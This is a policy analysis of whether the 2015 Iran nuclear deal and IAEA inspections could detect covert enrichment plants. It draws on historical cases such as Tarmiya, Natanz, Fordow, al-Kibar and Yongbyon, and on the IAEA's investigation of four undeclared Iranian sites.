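Two days after the signing, Acton (2015) judged in *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal* that the deal provided most of what was needed. Iran had not properly declared three of the four facilities where it had enriched uranium, so sneakout was still its most likely route to a bomb. But inspectors would now track uranium ore concentrate and centrifuge parts, and a new body would review Iran's nuclear-related imports. If a foreign intelligence agency saw Iran buy such goods outside that system, the purchase itself would be evidence of cheating. Acton admitted that inspectors might still miss a small plant, but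 thought sneakout would be much more likely without a deal.

In March, Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran’s nuclear breakout time* (2015) had used the same premise to defend the agreement then being negotiated. It called the fixation on breakout a distraction from transparency and monitoring, the two main safeguards against a secret plant.

Critics argued that if Iran was most likely to cheat at a hidden site, the deal was only as good as the inspectors' ability to find such sites and get in. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors’ Access to Suspicious Sites* objected that Iran could keep inspectors out for up to 54 days, because 30 days of dispute resolution could follow the 24-day process for requesting access before Iran faced any penalty. It also criticized the rule that the IAEA must first show Iran the basis for its suspicions, because intelligence agencies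 might withhold a tip if they knew that Iran would see it.

The same analysis accepted that inspectors would notice uranium or centrifuges missing from declared sites, but this protects only against a hybrid program that draws on those sites. A fully parallel program would use smuggled uranium and black-market parts, and UN experts had reported a month earlier that Iran had bought US-made centrifuge equipment through China. The Center also thought Iran was most likely to use a hidden site to design the weapon itself. Such work is easier to hide than enrichment, and Iran could finish it before the limits on enrichment expired.

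Eisenstadt came partway toward the critics' view. In a May study for the Washington Institute, he wrote that Iran would find it very hard to create secret facilities if it carried out the April outline as Washington described it, though he doubted that it would. After the final deal, he wrote in War on the Rocks' *How the Iran Deal Could Complicate U.S. Efforts* that the deal might help far less with covert sites than officials claimed. He argued that Iran would build more factories and infrastructure once sanctions were gone, which would make a secret plant easier to hide. Under the deal, Iran might also get foreign help protecting its nuclear sites from sabotage, and he feared that this would make cyber-spying harder.

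The Obama administration's main answer was that one hidden plant would not be enough. On the day of the signing, Kerry (2015) said in *Secretary of State John Kerry's Remarks on Nuclear Deal With Iran* that Iran would need "an entire covert supply chain" to feed it. Obama repeated the point the next day in the White House's *Press Conference by the President* (2015). He added that the Western powers would not need Russian or Chinese votes to override an Iranian refusal to admit inspectors, that nuclear material would leave traces, and that sanctions could snap back. If Iran cheated anyway, he said, the breakout time would give other countries a year to respond.

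That last point does not work against a secret plant. The one-year figure covered only the declared program, and work at a hidden plant could have been under way for months before anyone found it. The supply-chain answer is better because it makes a hybrid very risky and forces Iran to hide several operations instead of one, any of which could expose the program. The Bipartisan Policy Center was right that this does not rule out a parallel program, but neither did any alternative on offer. Much of the disagreement arose because Acton compared the deal with having no deal, while the Center compared it with inspections at any time and place.

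| Who | Main concern | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acton, November 2014 | Secret plant | Accept more centrifuges in return for transparency |
| Albright, Senate Foreign Relations Committee, December 2014 | Declared program first, then any route | Demand strict limits as well as stronger inspections |
| Crisis Group, March 2015 | Secret plant | Support a deal built on monitoring |
| Kerry and Obama, July 2015 | All routes | The deal covers both declared and secret plants |
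| Acton, July 2015 | Secret plant | The deal gives good protection, but no guarantee |
| Bipartisan Policy Center, July 2015 | Parallel plant or hidden weapons work | Access to suspected sites is too weak |
| Eisenstadt, War on the Rocks, after the deal | Secret plant | The deal helps less than officials claim |
| Gambill, Middle East Forum, July 2015 | Creepout | Small violations will go unpunished |

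### Creepout and the problem of small violations

Gambill's objection would apply even if inspectors could find every secret plant. In both breakout and sneakout, Iran's leaders would risk losing the deal's benefits to get a bomb soon. Gambill expected them to keep the benefits and comply only as much as they had to. They might, for instance, train crews to reconnect stored centrifuges quickly, which the deal did not explicitly forbid.

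Heinonen's Washington Institute fact sheet gives an example from before the deal. Under a November 2013 interim agreement, Iran was supposed to keep its stock of 3.5% uranium gas below 7.5 tons and convert any excess to oxide. By March 2015, no IAEA report had shown the stock below that level. Yet in July, Kerry credited Iran with nearly two years of "full compliance". Heinonen called the excess "creepout". A more forgiving observer could call it a conversion backlog, and none of the six powers abandoned the talks over it.

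The 2015 deal made small violations difficult to punish. Gambill read it as letting the other parties reimpose sanctions only through the UN Security Council, a step that would probably end the agreement. In August 2015 a witness from the Washington Institute told senators that if the only available sentence is death, prosecutors will pursue only capital crimes. In its testimony, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2015) added that Iran had its own "nuclear snapback," the ability to answer renewed sanctions by resuming its program, so European governments would hesitate to punish anything short of a flagrant breach.

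US officials agreed that Iran would probably cheat in small ways. In the Jerusalem Post's *US official*, Adam Szubin, a senior Treasury official, described a small breach as "sticking a toe across the line". He wanted a proportionate penalty each time, to discourage larger breaches. Iran had threatened to walk away from the deal if sanctions were reinstated "in whole or in part". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the deal recorded this threat but did not give Iran the right to carry it out. The phrase "in part" suggests that the negotiators had at least considered partial penalties. But even a mild penalty could end the deal if Iran carried out its threat, so Szubin's policy depended on governments being willing to take that risk over a minor offense.

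Clear limits make creepout harder because they leave less to argue about. Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, compares the 159-page 2015 deal with Iran's 2003 promise to suspend "all uranium enrichment" activities. Iran thought the 2003 promise still allowed it to make centrifuge parts and uranium gas, the European governments disagreed, and the agreement collapsed within a year. By contrast, the US director of national intelligence publicly judged in 2018 that Iran was complying with the 2015 deal, three months before President Trump withdrew from it. Two years of compliance count against Gambill's prediction that Iran would start stretching the limits as soon as it could, though they do not show what it would have done over fifteen years.

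The memorandum that ended the 2026 war between the United States and Iran went back to vague wording. Iran promised to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear program, but the text did not define that term. Acton notes that Iran could start digging out its buried enriched uranium and call the work environmental cleanup.

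## How secret nuclear plants have been discovered

Acton's argument depended on secret plants being hard to find, which can be tested against five well-documented cases since 1991. Where the starting date is known, outsiders took between 19 months and nine years to learn what was being built. In four of the five cases, they still found out before the plant could make enough material for a bomb, though only narrowly in Syria.

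| Plant | Work began | Outsiders identified it | First known lead | How close to operating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tarmiya, Iraq (enrichment) | 1982, as research elsewhere | June 1991 | Defector and reconnaissance photographs | Partly running; 18–30 months from a bomb's worth |
| Natanz, Iran (enrichment) | Some years before 2002 | August 2002, publicly | Iranian exile group | Several years away |
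| Fordow, Iran (enrichment) | 2002–2004, resumed 2006 | Some years before September 2009 | Western intelligence | At least a few months away |
| Al-Kibar, Syria (reactor) | 2001 | Spring 2007 | Intelligence on North Korean contacts | Weeks or months away |
| Yongbyon, North Korea (enrichment) | April 2009, by its own account | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visitors | Running, by its own account |

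### Two plants that intelligence agencies missed

Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, trace Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment to experiments at Tuwaitha in 1982. The enrichment machines, called calutrons, send a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ions more sharply. Iraq's nuclear program eventually employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

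American bombers destroyed the main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, before anyone on the American side knew what it was. Early in the 1991 war, a US plane that had been diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, which convinced analysts that the site was important. They thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory.

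IAEA inspectors arrived in May and found a stripped building and a 175-megawatt electrical substation. Iraq's cover story was that the site was a transformer factory, which would have needed far less power. During the visit, an Iraqi engineer defected and described a huge electromagnetic project. Veterans of the American calutron program of the 1940s then studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya, according to Thorne, while new reconnaissance images showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha.

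On June 28 inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound. From a water tower, some of them saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased the convoy and photographed its load, which included calutron magnets. Iraq declared its enrichment work nine days later. Eight of the 70 calutrons planned for Tarmiya's main hall had been running when the war began.

Nobody was looking for calutrons because most experts had dismissed them as slow and inefficient. In *Iraq's calutrons*, however, the physicist Gsponer (2001) recalls concluding in 1979 that Iraq had chosen to use them. He wrote his report on this only in 1995, which makes the claim hard to weigh. If he was right, Iraq was interested in calutrons before the 1981 Israeli air strike that Iraqi officials gave as their reason for turning to enrichment.

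The IAEA would have struggled to use a tip, partly because it needed strong evidence for a special inspection. Davis and Kay write that its directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, and that no treaty member ever asked for a special inspection in Iraq.

North Korea's enrichment plant escaped notice inside one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes how his hosts showed him the plant through a second-floor window on November 12, 2010. He had expected a few small cascades, but the chief process engineer told him the plant had 2,000 centrifuges and a capacity of 8,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. That would be enough to produce 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year if technicians rearranged the cascades. Hecker had been in the same building in February 2008,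 when it was a disused workshop for reactor fuel.

Hecker's hosts said that they had started construction in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled inspectors, and that the plant was now running. Hecker could not confirm that it was running. The speed surprised him because Iran had needed about 20 years to buy, build and operate cascades of that size. He was most concerned that North Korea had another plant of equal or larger capacity elsewhere.

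### Two plants found during construction

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, exposed the Natanz plant in August 2002. Iran had designed the plant for 50,000 centrifuges, according to Eisenstadt's Washington Institute study, but had not finished building it. Iran was already operating a smaller secret workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. Nephew notes that the exile group did not identify that site until February 2003.

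*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes a slower search in Syria. From 2001 US agencies collected information about contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and high-level Syrians. By 2003 they judged that the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, but they did not know where it was being done. In 2005 they learned of a joint project in the eastern region of Dayr az Zawr. Analysts searched images of the area and found a large building near the Euphrates that looked complete from the outside, but they could not tell what it was for.

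In spring 2007 the agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken by hand inside and outside the building. They showed a reactor vessel under construction, and analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to those in overhead images. Israel bombed the reactor on September 6. US officials believed it had been weeks, or possibly months, from starting up.

### Where the first leads came from

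In all five cases, the first known lead came from outside routine inspections. Intelligence agencies provided it for Fordow and the Syrian reactor, an exile group for Natanz, and a defector and reconnaissance photographs for Tarmiya. North Korea revealed its own plant.

No first lead is known to have come from supplier records either, though purchases added to the evidence. US officials said that in 2002 North Koreans were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria. Iraq's purchases were a missed chance to discover its enrichment work. A European foundry cast the iron cores for Iraq's calutron magnets from drawings that Iraq kept deliberately crude, and Iraqi workshops did the final machining. The IAEA got the foundry's drawing only after the war. Iraq had also bought enough aluminum tubing for 2,500 centrifuge housings.

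This tally is rough because governments protect their sources. US officials would not say whether US agencies had obtained the Syrian photographs, or which of the three allies had first learned of Fordow. Either discovery may have begun with an insider or a supplier.

The tally is also a poor test of what inspectors could do with better access. Under the old rules, they saw only the declared parts of Iraqi sites, and they were not in North Korea at all while it was installing the centrifuges. When they could take samples, they sometimes caught a lie, as in 1992, when their analysis contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium work. Inspectors also indirectly helped to find Fordow. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an official explained that their presence at Natanz had made it unattractive for producing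 bomb material. Iran's obvious alternative was a second, secret plant, so intelligence agencies looked for one.

### Why centrifuges give off weaker signals than reactors

A running reactor constantly produces heat, which its operators have to remove. In Syria, the builders laid pipes from the Euphrates up a canyon to an underground tank. Pumps would have driven the water through heat exchangers, and a second pipeline would have carried it back to the river. A reactor also needs a heavily reinforced vessel, which is difficult to disguise during construction. To get plutonium for a bomb, a government then needs a separate plant to extract it from the spent fuel.

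Centrifuges fit in an ordinary industrial building or a tunnel. The gas inside them is below atmospheric pressure, so a small leak tends to draw air in rather than let uranium out. Davis and Kay thought that even 1,000 centrifuges would be relatively easy to conceal. That many modern machines could enrich enough uranium for several bombs a year.

Centrifuges also need far less power than calutrons. At full capacity, Tarmiya's calutrons would have made 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. By Holdren's figures, modern commercial centrifuges could produce that much on less than a tenth of a megawatt. Older centrifuges like Iran's would use more, but still only a tiny fraction of what Tarmiya's substation could supply.

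Strong signals help only if analysts recognize them. Tarmiya had an enormous power supply, but analysts failed to connect it with enrichment. The Syrians hid their reactor's shape behind thin outer walls and a false roof, and US officials said the finished building showed no sign of the ventilation or cooling that a reactor needs. Nephew cites the Israeli strike to argue that even a carefully hidden reactor can be stopped in time. Israel did stop this one in time, but doing so required photographs from inside the building, six years after construction began.

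### Suspecting, locating and proving

When officials say they "knew about" a secret plant, they may mean that they suspected a program, had located the site, or could prove a violation in public. These steps can be years apart and need not come in that order. The United States suspected North Korea of enriching uranium for more than a decade without finding the plant at Yongbyon. In Iraq and Syria, it had pictures of the right building before it knew what was inside. Iran has said that the Isfahan plant of 2025 exists, but outsiders don't know its location.

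Fordow shows how long it can take to confirm a suspected site's purpose. Iran began construction there between 2002 and 2004 and resumed it in 2006, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009). By September 2009, US agencies had been watching the site for several years. Officials said they had information from the beginning that Iran intended it for centrifuges. But a tunnel at an early stage could serve many purposes, and they feared that Iran would offer another explanation. The Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reports that officials reached high confidence only in 2009. By then, Iran was installing the infrastructure that centrifuges require, according to *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, a set of US government talking points.

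Barack Obama learned of the plant as president-elect. The following summer, his administration asked American, British and French intelligence agencies to prepare a joint presentation for the IAEA. Iran then found out that the plant had been discovered, and on September 21 it sent the IAEA a short letter that mentioned a new "pilot-scale" plant but gave no details. The three governments briefed the IAEA on September 24 and revealed the plant publicly the next day. Inspectors entered the site a month later.

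US officials still had to argue that Iran had been required to declare the plant. A reporter at the briefing thought that Iran did not have to declare it yet, which would have been true under the old 180-day rule. Iran had since accepted a rule that required it to report a plant as soon as it decided to build one, but in March 2007 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by that rule. US officials replied that Iran could not withdraw on its own and that construction had begun before the announcement anyway.

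Finding a secret plant did not prove that a country had a bomb program. US intelligence agencies still judged that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, as The New Republic's *Iran* pointed out at the time. They had high confidence that the building in Syria was a reactor but low confidence that it was for weapons, because they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium and no work on a bomb.

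How much proof a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Israel needed a location and enough evidence to convince itself, and it bombed the Syrian reactor within months of receiving the photographs. The United States made its public case only in April 2008, after Syria had demolished and buried the ruins. The United States needed much more proof to impose UN sanctions on Iran, because it had to persuade Russia and China.

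Detection time was therefore about six years in Syria and at least three at Fordow. For a breakout at a declared plant, Heinonen's estimates ranged from a couple of weeks to about three months. Outsiders still found the Syrian and Iranian plants in time because both countries built slowly. North Korea's 19-month construction, if its account is true, would leave much less time for detection.

### The plants that nobody has found

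These cases cannot provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many secret plants have existed. The known record would be the same whether outsiders eventually learned of every plant or learned of only half, with another five still hidden. After Fordow came to light, a reporter asked how many more secret sites Iran had, and the officials declined to answer. In *What Else Is Iran Hiding?*, Gerami and Acton (2009) considered it a serious question whether Iran was concealing other parts of its nuclear infrastructure.

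The most informative cases are those where something other than a successful search revealed the truth. On the eve of the 1991 war, the US military's master list of targets in Iraq included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than 20, according to the Washington Institute study. North Korea's plant went undetected until the visit. These results are much worse than the histories of Natanz and Fordow would suggest, but they may be too pessimistic a guide to Iran. Iraq's program grew before the IAEA had its newer powers, and while the United States was favoring Iraq in the Iran-Iraq war. Iran, by contrast, has been a leading intelligence target for over 20 years.

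Even with near-total access, inspectors in Iraq could not rule out a hidden centrifuge plant. In 1992, Davis and Kay noticed that the centrifuges Iraq had handed over were cruder than the materials it admitted importing would suggest. They worried that a plant remained hidden, but none was ever found.

### Iraq in 2003

In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly on the false claim that it had revived its nuclear weapons program. IAEA inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and shortly before the invasion they told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revival.

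Nephew blames the error on US policymakers wrongly inferring that Iraq must have a covert program because it was not doing enough to help inspectors show that it had none. He adds that Iraq could have done very little to prove it had no program, beyond offering the robust access that it was reluctant to give. Politics also played a part. A chronology from NTI lists a 2008 report by the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose chairman said that the administration had presented intelligence "as fact when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or even nonexistent".

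A government acting on suspicion alone would have been right about Iraq in 1990 and wrong in 2003. Acting on a correct suspicion can also have bad consequences. The United States confronted North Korea over enrichment in October 2002, and Hecker writes that this ended the 1994 agreement under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium program.

The officials who presented the Syrian and Iranian cases seem to have had 2003 in mind, though they did not mention it. One said the agencies had learned from "previous experience" to separate evidence from assessment more rigorously. Another said of Fordow that such charges had to be made very credibly. Waiting for a stronger case lowered the risk of another false alarm, but it let Iran get within months of finishing the plant.

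## Inspectors' access to suspected sites

Getting inspectors into a suspected secret plant can spare governments the choice between waiting for proof and acting without it. In Iran, the IAEA's main right to visit undeclared places came from the Additional Protocol, which sets no deadline for resolving a refusal. The 2015 deal added a procedure that was supposed to end any dispute over access within 24 days.

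### The Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1

Under the Additional Protocol, a state declares much more, so inspectors have more to compare with satellite images, trade records and tips from governments. When something does not fit, the IAEA asks the state to explain. It can also request "complementary access", the protocol's term for a non-routine visit. At places the state has never declared, inspectors mainly take environmental samples. The state may limit what they see to protect military or commercial secrets.

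Code 3.1, part of a technical supplement to the safeguards agreement, covers when a government must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant. Its original version contained the 180-day rule that Iraq exploited. The modified version requires the government to submit design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorizes construction, whichever comes first. The government must provide more detail as the design develops, so inspectors can check the building against the drawings during construction.

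The modified code also makes a secret construction site much stronger evidence, because building a plant without declaring it is already a violation.

Iran accepted the modified code in 2003. In the 2015 deal it promised to apply the code for as long as its safeguards agreement remained in force, whereas the limits on centrifuges had end dates. But in February 2024 Iran told the IAEA that the modified code was "suspended" and that only the original rule bound it, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The IAEA replied that Iran could not change the code on its own, and that the deal's troubles did not justify the suspension because the deal had no legal effect on Iran's safeguards obligations.

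Late notice can keep inspectors from seeing a site, as it did at the enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant one day before the June 2025 war, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026), and inspectors had no time to visit before the bombing. Seventeen months later Iran had still not let them in, and the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

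### The 24-day procedure

The UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016) reproduces the full text of the 2015 deal. Section Q of Annex I covers access to sites Iran has not declared. It excludes no type of site, though the IAEA may not use its requests to interfere with Iran's military activities.

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The IAEA tells Iran the basis for its concern and asks for clarification | None |
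| 2 | If the explanation fails, the IAEA requests access in writing, with reasons. Iran may propose another way to settle the concern | 14 days from the request |
| 3 | If they cannot agree, the members of the Joint Commission consult and may advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes out of eight | 7 days |
| 4 | Iran carries out the solution | 3 days |

The 24 days start when the IAEA requests access, which may be well after it first raises its concern. The Bipartisan Policy Center described Iran's written clarifications as part of the first two weeks, but under the deal's text they come before the request. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* reported the objection that this earlier stage has no time limit, so Iran could stall, for example by questioning the source of a tip. But the deal sets no minimum wait either, so the IAEA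 could request access as soon as it decided that Iran's explanation was inadequate.

Iran, the six powers and the European Union each had one vote on the Joint Commission. The five Western members could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China. Most of the commission's other decisions required consensus, which would have given Iran a veto. According to EEAS's *Annex 4 Joint Commission*, the commission also had no quorum requirement, so Iran and its partners could not block a decision by staying away.

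The Western members had exactly the five votes the rule required, so a single abstention among them would have had the same effect as a vote against. After the United States left the deal in 2018, they had only four. They would then have needed Russia or China to vote with them to overrule Iran, unless the deal's remaining members changed the threshold.

Even with five votes, the commission could only "advise" on the "necessary means" of resolving the concern, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2015) noted. Those means did not have to include a visit. INSS, an Israeli research institute, points out that only the IAEA could start the process, so a government with a tip had to persuade the agency first.

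If Iran ignored the commission's advice, it would be in breach of the deal on day 25. The further 30 days of dispute resolution that critics objected to could then begin.

### Could Iran remove the evidence in time?

Olli Heinonen, the former IAEA safeguards chief, thought even 24 days gave Iran too long to clean up. He said Iran had completely renovated its secret workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company within two weeks of the IAEA's request for access, with new floors, walls and air-handling systems.

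Nephew replied that Iran had about six months after the workshop's exposure in February 2003. Inspectors got limited access in March and full access in May, but Iran did not let them take samples until August. The inspectors still found traces of enriched uranium. Nephew argued that under the 2015 deal, such behavior would have brought back UN sanctions within six months.

Sampling can work after a renovation because handling uranium spreads microscopic particles of it, which settle on surfaces and in dust. Inspectors wipe the surfaces with cloth, and laboratories measure the isotopes in individual particles. The results can show whether someone has enriched the uranium and sometimes where it came from. Acton pointed out that Syria had also tried to clean up the site of its bombed reactor, and inspectors still found nuclear material there. He thought a perfect clean-up would take many months,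 if it was possible at all.

Testing for uranium is a good way to detect a working enrichment plant. A plant still under construction has no uranium in it, so inspectors would have to recognize its equipment instead. Iran would find it difficult to remove thousands of centrifuges and their pipework in 24 days without being detected by satellite or reported by an informer.

Access within 24 days is much less useful for detecting weapons design work. Section T of the deal's Annex I banned Iran from using computer models to simulate a nuclear explosion. These models leave no nuclear particles, and their users can delete them or carry them away in minutes. Section T also restricted certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras, which engineers can test with ordinary explosives and no nuclear material. The IAEA could use the 24-day procedure to request access for these activities too, but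 its inspectors might find an empty office or a damaged bunker that proves little.

Some weapons work leaves uranium behind. JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020) says that the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at Parchin, a military base where the agency suspected work on nuclear weapons. JINSA complained that the agency had let Iran inspect the base itself. The particles turned up even though Iran had razed and paved over the suspected test site and, if JINSA is right, had carried out the inspection.

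### "Anytime, anywhere" inspections

Many critics wanted inspectors to be able to go anywhere in Iran at any time. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and one of the negotiators, said in April 2015 that the United States expected such access, and Senator Tom Cotton attacked the final deal for not providing it. Nephew thought this demand was unrealistic except in a postwar setting like Iraq in the 1990s.

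Acton argued that this kind of access was unnecessary, because uranium traces would outlast a short delay. It was also insufficient, he argued, because inspectors could not visit every building in Iran that might hide a plant and would first need some evidence about where to look.

He was right that inspectors need a lead, but the rules on access affect how good the lead has to be. Under the deal, a refusal of access could bring back all UN sanctions. The Bipartisan Policy Center expected inspectors to avoid such a confrontation when they had only a vague suspicion: "No one would want to cause a diplomatic fracas over a shed." With an unconditional right of access, they could routinely check weak leads.

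### Four undeclared sites

From 2018 the IAEA used its powers to investigate whether Iran had declared all the nuclear material and activities from its pre-2003 program, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* explains. The investigation came to focus on four sites that Iran had never declared. The dates of clean-up and access below come from the IAEA's comprehensive report of May 2025.

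| Site | Signs of clean-up | Request | Access | Uranium found by sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lavisan-Shian | Dec. 2003–Mar. 2004 | 2004 | June 28, 2004 | None |
| Varamin | Jan.–May 2004 | Jan. 2020, refused | Sept. 28, 2020 | Natural |
| Turquzabad | July 2018–Feb. 2019 | Early 2019 | Feb. 22, 2019 | Natural, depleted and low-enriched |
| Marivan | July–Dec. 2019 and Dec. 2020–Jan. 2021 | Jan. 2020, refused | Aug. 27, 2020 | Depleted |

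In every case, the IAEA had a lead before it asked to visit. Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran, became publicly known in September 2018. For Varamin and Marivan, the agency had photographs taken on the ground, which its analysts matched to satellite images, in Marivan's case by recognizing the shape of the mountains.

The IAEA could not at first confirm the public claims about the warehouse at Turquzabad, so it watched the site by satellite. From November 2018 it saw workers scraping the ground. It questioned Iran in January 2019, and inspectors arrived in late February, almost five months after the site became public. The agency's own caution caused much of that delay. Iran Watch's *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location* describes earth and rubble spread over the places where shipping containers had stood.

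Inspectors found uranium particles anyway, some enriched to as much as 18%, but the containers were gone. The IAEA concluded that they had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both, and that Iran had moved some of the containers intact to an unknown place. A faster visit would have helped a great deal, because the samples showed only what had been in the warehouse.

From 1999 to 2003, Iran ran a pilot plant at Varamin that processed uranium ore into oxide and perhaps made small amounts of uranium gas. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004 and scraped the ground. More than 16 years later, inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, which strongly supports Acton's view that traces last. Iran said the site had produced sodium sulfate, but neither the samples nor satellite images matched this account.

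**Lavisan-Shian.** Iran removed every building from this site in Tehran and, according to Nephew, three feet of topsoil. In *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025), Albright, Burkhard and Stricker write that the demolition and soil removal ruled out environmental sampling and that Iran refused to let inspectors examine the rubble. The demolition took about four months, much longer than 24 days. A public source had mentioned the site in May 2003, seven months before the work began, but Iran did not start applying the Additional Protocol until that December.

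The IAEA had to rely on other evidence to learn what had happened there. It concluded that in 2003 Iran had drilled and processed natural uranium metal to make neutron sources, small devices that help start a bomb's chain reaction. Iran had built these into scaled-down implosion systems, which use explosives to squeeze a core, and had set off at least two.

**Marivan** was an explosives test area with a group of support buildings nearby. Iran began demolishing the support buildings in July 2019, immediately after the IAEA told it what the Turquzabad samples had shown. Inspectors later found depleted uranium particles in the support area. They could not enter the control bunker at the test area, and Iran then removed it.

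The IAEA assessed that Iran conducted four tests with full-scale implosion systems at Marivan in 2003. It based this assessment on photographs and other information, not on the uranium particles found there. Iran eventually suggested that the particles came from another country's mining decades earlier, which is a possible explanation. In 2023 the IAEA stopped treating the particles as an open question but kept its assessment of the tests. Albright and colleagues stress that the agency's phrase for closing its inquiries at Marivan and Lavisan-Shian, "no longer outstanding", does not mean "resolved".

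### What the uranium revealed

The IAEA also used isotopes to connect the sites. In the 1990s, a Tehran laboratory made uranium metal from imported material with an unusual amount of uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors. Some particles from Turquzabad had the same isotopic signature, so material or equipment from the laboratory had probably been stored there.

The same signature showed that some of Iran's declared uranium was missing. In 2022 Iran dissolved about 300 kg of uranium scrap and waste from the laboratory at a declared plant. The solution contained a lower share of uranium-236 than the laboratory's material should have given, so other uranium must have been mixed in, and the IAEA could calculate how much. After subtracting this amount, the IAEA found less uranium in the waste than Iran had declared in 2003. The difference was far too large to be a measurement error.

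In its reply in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/1297*, Iran says that it has declared all its nuclear material and blames the contamination on sabotage. Sampling alone cannot rule out that someone planted the particles. But sabotage does not explain the photographs or the demolitions, and Iran offered no convincing evidence of it. When inspectors asked whether security cameras at Turquzabad had recorded the saboteurs, Iran replied that it had installed the cameras only after the site became public, but photographs taken before then show them already in place.

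In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). Turquzabad had stored material or equipment from the program between 2009 and 2018. The agency formally found that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It left out Marivan because it does not know whether Iran carried out the tests it had planned there with nuclear material.

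The agency could not say whether the undeclared material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or kept outside safeguards. It also had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents. According to Albright and colleagues, these included questions inspectors planned to ask, so Iran could prepare its answers and perhaps its sites. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* reported that in June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, citing repeated clean-ups and inaccurate explanations.

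### The powers that the IAEA used

The IAEA based its questions on Article 69 of Iran's safeguards agreement and Article 4.d of the Additional Protocol, according to its 2022 report on the four sites. It made its 2019 and 2020 visits, and its 2004 visit to Lavisan-Shian, under the protocol's complementary access provisions. Nobody appears to have invoked the 24-day procedure.

Iran's stonewalling violated the Additional Protocol, which does not let a state refuse a visit simply because it objects. JINSA nevertheless blamed the stonewalling on the deal's weak access rules. Those rules could have helped if anyone had used them, since they at least included a deadline.

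There were plausible reasons not to try. The investigation concerned Iran's older safeguards obligations, and the deal said that its own procedure did not affect the IAEA's existing powers. After the United States withdrew, the Western members no longer had five votes. The United States had also reimposed its own sanctions, so Iran had less to lose if the deal collapsed.

Whether 24 days was too long was therefore never tested in practice. Without a deadline, Iran kept inspectors out of Marivan for about seven months and Varamin for about eight. The refusals ended after Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, went to Tehran and agreed a joint statement with Iran on August 26, 2020. Inspectors visited Marivan the next day. Iran stopped applying the protocol six months later.

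## Monitoring of uranium, centrifuge parts and purchases

Inspectors usually need a lead before they ask to visit a suspected site, and much of the 2015 deal could help produce leads. The IAEA would track Iran's uranium from an early stage of processing and count the main parts of its centrifuges, and the UN Security Council would have to approve most of Iran's nuclear-related purchases abroad. A secret enrichment plant would then need its own secret supply of uranium, centrifuges and imported equipment, as well as a hidden building.

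Nephew argued that Iran would in effect have to build its enrichment program a second time. The longer this took, the more chances spies and satellites would get to detect it.

### What the IAEA monitored, and for how long

| Link | What Iran accepted | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium ore concentrate | The IAEA follows all of it to a declared conversion plant | 25 years |
| Rotor tubes and bellows | The IAEA counts and numbers them and monitors the machines that make them | 20 years |
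| Stored centrifuges | The IAEA monitors them continuously, and Iran may use them only as replacements | 15 years |
| Nuclear and dual-use imports | The Security Council approves most purchases in advance | 10 years |

Mills turn uranium ore into a powder called ore concentrate, or "yellowcake". Iraq had exploited the lack of monitoring at this stage. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) let inspectors use seals and cameras to confirm that all the concentrate Iran produced or imported went to the conversion plant at Isfahan or to any conversion plant built later. By Holdren's formula, one bomb takes about 5.6 tonnes of natural uranium, so inspectors had to be able to detect fairly small losses.

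Iran could instead try to smuggle in uranium. The UN had banned uranium imports to Iran in 2006, and Nephew knew of no verified delivery in the nine years since, apart from fuel for the Bushehr power reactor. That is encouraging, though the record includes only deliveries that outsiders detected.

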